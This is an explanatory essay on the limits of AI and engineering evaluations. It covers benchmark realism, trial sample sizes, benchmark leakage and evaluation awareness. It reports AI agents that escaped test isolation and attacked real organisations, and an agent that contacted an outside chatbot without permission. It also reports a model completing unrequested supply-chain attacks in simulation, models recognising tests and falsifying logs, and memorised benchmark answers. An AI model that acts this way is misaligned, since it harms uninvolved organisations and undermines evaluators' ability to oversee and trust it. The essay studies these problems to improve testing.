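A project's decision to merge or reject a change doesn't reliably show whether the change works. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and found that some went unmerged because of timing or the project's workflow. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that were supposed to make programs faster. Only one in nine included a performance test, and including one made no detectable difference to whether the project merged the change. Most of the tests that projects did merge also passed on the old, slow code,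 so they couldn't have shown an improvement.

When the researchers reran some of the rejected changes, a quarter of them showed the claimed improvement. Maintainers had therefore rejected some real improvements, and they presumably accepted some changes that didn't make the program faster. Measuring both versions of the program under controlled conditions gives better evidence about speed than the maintainers' decision, even though the decision is what happens in practice.

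Benchmark designers have started to build maintainers' standards into their tests. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark uses criteria that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours per task writing. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the hardest tasks, scored 13.4% on them in June 2026. It is newer than any model METR reviewed, but the tasks are also much harder, so the low score doesn't show that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has grown.

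### Agents on live websites

By early 2025, several companies were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people checked the record of every attempt. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. The other four, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored between 28% and 31%.

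Saved copies of websites don't explain the difference, because WebVoyager also uses the live web. Its tasks were easier and its scoring was more lenient. A language model had written many of the tasks, which cover only 15 websites. Xue and colleagues made a crude agent that typed the request into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from the new benchmark.

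WebVoyager's automatic judge also read the agent's final message, which sometimes described things the agent hadn't done. With GPT-4o, the judge agreed with human judges about 74% of the time. Xue and colleagues wrote a judge that ignores the final message and looks at the important screenshots, and it agreed with people about 85% of the time.

The published scores also would not have helped someone choose between Operator and another agent, Browser Use. Both had scored nearly 90% on WebVoyager, but on the new tasks Operator scored 61% and Browser Use 30%.

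Online-Mind2Web also differs from normal use. Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google, because they wanted to measure how well agents navigate websites. Real users have no reason to impose that rule, so some of the drop in scores comes from an unrealistic restriction. But the team also made the test easier by leaving out websites with strong bot protection, which would block an agent in practice. Tasks on live websites also go out of date quickly. Of 650 older tasks that the team checked, 47% no longer worked or had outdated answers.

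Later results on Online-Mind2Web show how much factors other than ability affect the score. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 combinations of model and harness, which used GPT-5, scored 42.3%, well below Operator's earlier 61%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38% in the Browser Use harness, compared with 56% for Claude Computer Use 3.7 in the first study. The harnesses differed, the websites had presumably changed, and the judging may have differed too, so the lower scores are not evidence of a decline in ability.

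### Where a controlled test predicts well

In one of METR's comparisons, benchmark results roughly matched results on real issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time at tasks from METR's own benchmark collection that take people an hour. On the 18 real issues, which took slightly longer on average, it passed the tests 38% of the time. The margin of error was 19 points, but the real issues were clearly not much harder than the artificial ones. The success rate fell much further, to none out of 15, when a careful reading replaced the automatic tests.

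If that pattern is general, a developer who can afford only one kind of realism should choose a realistic standard of acceptance over a realistic source of tasks. The medical study suggests a different priority, because results worsened when a user was added, even though the cases stayed the same. Neither study measures how much freezing the environment reduces accuracy, and the web comparison doesn't either, since both benchmarks used live sites.

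Rankings have held best when models of very different quality do one clearly defined task and are all scored by the same rule. Image classification met those conditions for most of a decade. Companies' published scores for language models and agents often don't meet them, because each company may choose its own harness and judge, and the leading products are usually close together. METR's data suggest that a large lead on a coding benchmark still indicates which model is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 30 passing changes to review, less than half as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no plausible difference in coding style would put it ahead.

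The gap seems widest where a test supplies something that users must ordinarily provide themselves. The medical cases listed every symptom. The software tests left out standards that experienced maintainers apply without listing them, though METR notes that smaller projects may not need such high standards. Task length also matters. On Online-Mind2Web, average success was 32 points lower on tasks that take a person six to ten steps than on tasks that take up to five, and another 15 points lower on longer tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded on 90% of the short tasks, about the rate that the optimistic reports had claimed for web agents in general.

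*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI scientist has more difficulty when its mistakes are harder to detect. A proof checker can find a mistake in a mathematical argument within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months and give an ambiguous result. This delay also makes benchmarks for such work hard to check, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time anyone knows how the materials turned out.

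## What realistic tests cost in noise, money and harm

Fatal car crashes are so rare that a fleet of driverless cars can cover millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Showing on real roads that driverless cars have a lower death rate would require test driving on the order of 100 million miles.

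### Counting miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance in 2016 for RAND, an American research organisation. Suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*), the same formula that applied to a car with an occasional fault. To rule out a rate of *r* at 95% confidence, a fleet must drive so far that cars with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

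e^(−*rm*) = 0.05

*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial and solve (1 − *r*)^*m* = 0.05, which gives almost the same answer because *r* is tiny. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

That would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The margin of error on a count of *x* random events is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because cars with half the death rate would have to drive twice as far to produce 96 deaths.

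A single death also raises the requirement. The chance of at most one death is e^(−*rm*) × (1 + *rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 4.74. That takes 435 million miles, so a fleet that had one death just before 275 million miles would need another 160 million without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats the same problem with Bayesian statistics. Based on other evidence, the assessor starts with some confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. The number of extra miles depends on that confidence, which may well differ between a manufacturer and a regulator.

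Showing that driverless cars cause fewer injuries takes far fewer miles than showing that they cause fewer deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries for every 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. That is a minimum, because real cars do have injury crashes, but a company can drive a few million miles before it launches a product, though not the 275 million needed for deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

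### What 271 million driverless miles show

Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

Waymo's total is just short of 275 million miles, but that threshold depends on the death rate used. In later testimony, RAND used the 2015 American rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate, the same formula gives 267 million miles, which Waymo has already passed.

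The formula also applies only if nobody has died. According to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another driver hit him and drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the death still counts, because the human death rate includes every death regardless of fault and Waymo counts its own crashes the same way. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate statistical test of fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a comparison for them.

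The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo pools the versions because dividing the data would leave too few miles in each group. A strict test of the current version would have to restart after every update, and no version is likely to last for 275 million miles. Most of the driving took place in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, so it provides no evidence about driving in snow.

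The evidence is strong for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, roughly 3 compared with an expected 58.

The company calculated these figures itself, although it uses public crash reports and lets others download the data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a separate body, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving and found a 68% lower crash rate and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

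Waymo's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough to show a difference in injury crashes, but too few to show one in crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a difference too large to be chance. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury. They would have had about a 30% chance of having none (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30), so even a record of zero would be weak evidence that Waymo was safer on this measure.

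Common crashes give only a rough estimate of how often rare, fatal ones happen. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, but the reduction in deaths could be larger or smaller because the cars avoid some crashes better than others. They have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer where one vehicle runs into the back of another. The change in deaths depends on how deadly the remaining crashes are. It would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious injuries killed more people than human drivers do, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

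Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes because they are so rare. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method tests the car on dozens of rare events without waiting for them to happen, but it covers only crashes that people cause, and a driverless car may have other kinds of fatal crashes.

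### How much video it takes to compare two algorithms

Realistic tests can be slow even when the outcome they measure is an everyday annoyance, such as a stalled video. In 2019, researchers at Stanford ran Puffer, a free public website that streamed six television channels. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare algorithms that decide how much to compress each two-second piece of video. Too much compression makes the picture poor, while too little may make the next piece arrive late and stall the video. Puffer assigned each viewing session to an algorithm at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had.

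| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based control (simple) | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |
| Pensieve (trained in simulation) | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| Fugu (trained on Puffer's own traffic) | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |

Only 3% of the 458,801 streams in the main comparison stalled, so chance had a large effect on the totals. A few viewers with bad connections could make an algorithm look poor. Session lengths also varied widely. Even after 1.75 years of video for each algorithm, the margin of error on its stalling was between 10% and 17% of the average.

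Earlier research claimed improvements of 3% to 25% for new algorithms, often from real-world trials lasting only hours or days. Many of those improvements were no larger than Puffer's margins of error after a far longer trial. Even a Facebook trial of an algorithm similar to Pensieve, with 30 million streams, detected no change in stalling beyond the noise.

If two algorithms each have a margin of error of 10%, the margin on the difference between them is 10% × √2, or about 14%. Reducing that to 5% takes about eight times as much data, or 14 years of video for each algorithm, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Puffer was then streaming about 50 days of video a day, so collecting enough for both algorithms would have taken about seven months. European regulators could allow for noise in road emissions tests by accepting results above the limit, but this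 doesn't work for comparing two algorithms because there is no limit to adjust.

An emulator, which imitates a network inside a computer, removes most of this noise because both algorithms can play the same clip over the same recorded connection. Yan and colleagues built one from American broadband recordings, but its results differed from those on real traffic. Pensieve stalled least in the emulator, while on real traffic the simple algorithm was statistically indistinguishable from it on stalls and had better picture quality. A version of Fugu trained in the emulator performed much worse with real viewers than every other algorithm. In terms of the earlier error formula, the emulator reduced noise but added an offset that could be measured only with real traffic.

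The expensive test was worth running because it showed that sophisticated methods didn't reliably beat an old, simple one, and that the best method was trained on real connections. The differences were large enough, relative to the margins of error, to establish both findings.

Puffer was much less useful for testing small refinements. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day, and in August 2019 they compared the current version with ones trained up to six months earlier. Even with more than 100 days of video for each, they couldn't detect a difference. Puffer kept running, and *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports almost three years of results. The retrained version spent 4.17% less time stalled than the version from February 2019, and its picture quality was 0.17% better. Those results came too late for a developer deciding in 2019 whether to pay for daily retraining.

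### Novices in a biology laboratory

A website can collect thousands of sessions a day, but a trial that brings people into a laboratory gets far fewer. Language models score well on tests of biological knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

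The participants had five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded in the three central tasks, which was the main outcome.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and experts had forecast 12% and 27% for the study. At those rates, 150 people would have been enough. At the actual rate without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

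A larger trial would have been very expensive. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The 153 participants had already spent more than 22,000 paid hours in the laboratory.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get more information from the data. This analysis suggested that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% chance of some benefit. They also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them.

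Partial progress is a sensible measure when hardly anyone finishes, but someone who gets further before failing has still not made a virus. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They helped less with assembling DNA, because they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

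The trial was expensive but still left out much of what a real attempt would involve. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and because the tasks were separate, nobody had to carry one product through the whole process. These omissions probably made success easier. Participants also couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, which probably made it harder. A larger budget wouldn't completely close the gap, because no ethics board would approve a fully realistic trial with a dangerous virus.

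Realistic trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By autumn 2026, the models they had tested were more than a year old. They warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that current models could do. The results of a trial like this one describe models that many people have stopped using, whereas researchers can run a benchmark on a new model the day it is released.

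### Programmers who won't work without AI

In METR's trial of AI help for programmers, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had made them 20% faster, an error that more participants would not have corrected.

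The confidence interval for the slowdown from AI tools in METR's trial ran from about 2% to 39%, so the trial established little about its size. METR paid developers $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in total at an average of two hours a task. The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025.

METR began a larger trial later that year. In February 2026 it announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it no longer trusted the method. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

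Leaving these tasks out distorts the result even if the remaining tasks are assigned at random. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on everything would save 25% of her time. If she keeps the first five out of the trial, the other five will show no saving. Including a thousand developers who did the same would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be zero.

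The raw figures from the new trial suggested a speed-up of about 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. That is plausible, but the data can't show how much larger. The gaps also get worse as the tools improve, because developers give up more when they agree to work without them.

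Agents also made working time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent and turns to a different task while it works has no clear number of hours to report for either task. An artificial test avoids both problems because the tester chooses the tasks and can measure the time exactly, but the tasks are no longer the ones developers would have done. METR could also pay more, assign shorter tasks or observe what developers do without forbidding anything. Observation is the most realistic of these options but provides the weakest evidence about causes.

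### Harm to people outside the test

The participants in these trials agreed to take part, but testing an AI agent that has tools and a network connection can also affect people who have never heard of the test.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests, which dated back to April, were misconfigured. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

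OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation, and moved to contain them. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

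Both companies then stopped some of their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause of training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

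The designers of the tests behind the July incidents intended to keep them controlled, and did not knowingly accept danger to outsiders for the sake of realism. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic blamed a mistake in the set-up of its tests. The incidents are therefore mainly evidence about how far anyone can trust the containment of an artificial test, and reveal little about how dangerous a carefully supervised live test would be.

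Repeating a test is the usual remedy for noise, but it can increase the harm because each run gives the agent another opportunity to escape. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an outside system, the chance that at least one of a thousand runs will do so is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). More capable agents may also find a weakness that earlier ones missed, so a clean record with last year's model is poor evidence that the same environment will contain this year's.

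The pauses in cybersecurity evaluations also delay the discovery of problems. During a pause, a company doesn't learn what its newest model can do, and neither do outside evaluators who depend on access. The delay may be justified after an intrusion into someone else's computers, but it comes when people most want to know about any problems.

### Simulated organisations as targets

One way to limit the harm from realistic tests is to simulate the outside world without any connection to the real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a fully simulated test of a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release. The test did not include OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous activity. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain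 attack, one that spreads through software other organisations rely on, against targets outside its assignment and without being asked. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

Running the same test on the live internet would have been indefensible, because at Astra's rate, 100 runs would have produced about 29 completed attacks on uninvolved organisations. In simulation, AISI could let an attack finish, count it, reset the environment and give another model the same opportunity. A supervised live test would give less information even if it were safe, because a supervisor who stops the agent at the first suspicious step can't find out whether it would have continued.

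The simulation doesn't measure how often Astra would do this in use. Most customers don't give an agent a cybersecurity task, and the released product has the filters in place. The simulation's designers also decided how well defended its organisations were. A real company may have an employee who notices something odd and disconnects a server, in which case the simulated rate would be too high. It may also have an old system that nobody has looked at for years and that no designer would think to include, which would make the simulated rate too low.

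The comparison between the two models is more reliable, since both faced the same conditions. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that Astra is more inclined or more able to attack out-of-scope targets in that setting, but would need another test to separate inclination from ability. A model that never tries and a model that tries and fails both count as no attack, although a more capable successor to the one that tried would be much more dangerous.

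If Astra had completed no attacks, the result would have been harder to interpret, as negative results are in other tests of what a system can do. The simulation might have lacked something that would have prompted or enabled the model to attack, and a model that recognises a fake network may behave differently on a real one.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism without a live connection by installing the software that real companies use, including its known faults, and filling the network with records of ordinary activity. For video, Yan and colleagues similarly suggested bringing recordings from real connections into repeatable emulators. Testers could use the logs from July's incidents in the same way. If agents in the simulation behave quite differently from those that reached real systems, the simulation needs more work.

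Organisations can also agree to be targets. Companies already hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and some might accept an AI agent on the same terms, with staff ready to disconnect it. Such a test would involve real computers and defenders, but the organisation's consent wouldn't cover its customers or suppliers. An agent that goes beyond its assigned targets in more than a quarter of simulated runs is a poor candidate for this kind of test, even if its developers would learn a lot from it.

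## Systems that are fitted to the test or recognise it

A test that represents actual use well can become less representative even if the test itself doesn't change. Developers learn what raises the score, test questions end up in models' training data, and some systems can tell a test from real use and behave differently when tested. The most repeatable tests are the most exposed to these problems because their conditions are fixed and often public.

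Tuning can inflate a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 500 tasks. All 20 are equally good in use, but some happen to suit those tasks better, so their scores vary, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version will look about 2.8 points better than it is. Running it again on the same tasks will reproduce the high score, but testing it on 500 new tasks would remove the advantage. The size of this effect varies in practice, and Recht and colleagues found little sign of it after almost ten years of work on ImageNet.

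### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software could detect a test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers while its steering wheel stays still. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test procedure, the engine ran with full pollution control. On the road, the engine switched to another mode, in which the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

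The conditions that made the test repeatable also made it easy for the software to recognise. If testers had varied the speeds at random, the software would have found the test harder to recognise, but two laboratories would have found it harder to get the same figure. Repeating the standard test could not expose the software, because the software recognised the test every time.

Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's deception in emissions tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both passed the laboratory test on rollers. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the driving conditions alone could not explain the result. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software, but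 California's regulator found that the updated cars still polluted too much on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. European researchers had already been reporting high diesel emissions for years. The American case went further because the researchers compared the same cars in both settings, and because a regulator with the power to withhold approval kept asking about the difference.

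In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024), the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal uses the scandal as a warning for AI and advises testers to "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial". He had helped to run a competition for programs that mark brain tumours on scans and indicate where they are unsure. A rule that only penalised mistaking healthy tissue for a tumour would have given full marks to a program that never reported a tumour. The organisers closed loopholes like this one, but some participants then inflated their safety scores by exploiting a calculation that divided by a very small number. Gal recommends testing AI systems on questions that participants never see. A public ranking based on such questions still reveals some information about them, since participants can keep whichever changes improve their position.

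Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Training rewards whatever gets good results, and working out how the grading is done sometimes helps. The developer may then be as misled as the regulator, and an investigator can't trace the behaviour to a line of code or to an engineer who wrote it.

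### Leaked test questions

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 public software projects, and many companies train their models on code from those projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models remembered the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to question three other models. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from only the task's ID. These selected cases show that tasks had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised any model's score.

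The audit also found faults in the scoring that make a leak more useful to a model. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, the tests for one task require a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, while a model that has seen the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description left out.

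About 82 of the benchmark's tasks, or 16%, are flawed. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so part of any much higher score would probably come from memory or lucky guesses.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer leaks. In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers counted 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

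On the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tasks whose tests accept incomplete work account for 4.1%. The model must have passed the rest despite overly strict tests or misleading or incomplete descriptions. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing, and has also called for tasks to be written privately. Secrecy protects the tasks but makes their faults harder to find. Both audits depended on reviewers who could read the tasks and their scoring tests, which outsiders can't do with a private benchmark.

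### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

New questions don't prevent a model from recognising that it is taking a test. The most direct way to measure this ability is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They asked each model up to five differently worded questions about a transcript and used the share of "test" answers as the score.

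They summarise the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. Asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of every conversation, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising them all equally doesn't change it.

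Some of what looks like awareness of testing may be a reaction to writing style. When six models judged one another's coding conversations, all of them rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, although it has nothing to do with whether the conversation was real. A further limitation is that Li and colleagues have to assume the models answer honestly.

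Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work at an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. When asked, the preview version was slightly better than Sonnet at telling these tests from real use, so a model that mentions tests less often doesn't necessarily recognise them less often.

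A model can start to mention tests more often in its reasoning during training that has nothing to do with safety tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported on a part of o3's training that rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks. This training included no alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Over this period, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that o3 also reasoned more about grading and monitoring in general, which the paper calls metagaming, even in tests where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed.

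A model that recognises a test does not always behave well in it. The earlier research found that o3's remarks about being in a test affected how often it misbehaved. But in several tests, o3 misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start, even though it reasoned more about who might be watching.

A lack of metagaming in a model's written reasoning is also hard to interpret. One test strongly pushes the model towards a goal that it can reach by falsifying a log. Between the end of this training and o3's release, misbehaviour in the test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

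### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

Testers can make recognition harder by making a test more realistic, but a model may respond to different cues from a person. SWE-bench looks realistic to a programmer, since every task is a fault that someone reported in working software. GPT-5.2 nevertheless classified every SWE-bench transcript it was given as a test. When OpenAI's researchers read its reasoning, they found that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". A model might also use statistical patterns or the timing of messages, which *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* lists among the cues that a person would miss.

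Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the task from cues in the environment. To make the environment more realistic, they copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had another model play the user and supply the tools' output. They ran ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code in this simulation, then showed models pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But every model rated sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work, because the task itself was suspicious.

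Souly and colleagues point out that a task that makes an agent suspect a test may not spoil the results if it would arouse the same suspicion in real use. This is reasonable for tasks that agents already do, but less reassuring for tasks that no agent has yet been given in real use, because nobody knows what other evidence the agent would have that the situation was real.

A more thorough approach is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details. They pick a user's message at random, keep everything up to that point, and delete the old model's reply. The new model writes its own reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

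To measure awareness, they had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations. Separate copies of the model then classified the transcripts, and other monitoring models searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs of awareness:

| Source of transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
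| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |
| OpenAI's private coding tasks | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

Replaying conversations lowered the rate at which GPT-5.2 took them for tests to about the rate in real use. The model might still be able to tell a real conversation from a replayed one if it saw them side by side. GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it replayed. A new model would be continuing an older model's replies, which might help it recognise the replay. Li and colleagues tested a related problem by having models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, and found that the original writer's style still affected the scores.

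The replays predicted behaviour fairly well. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between successive models, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They also badly underestimated how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which should be possible to fix.

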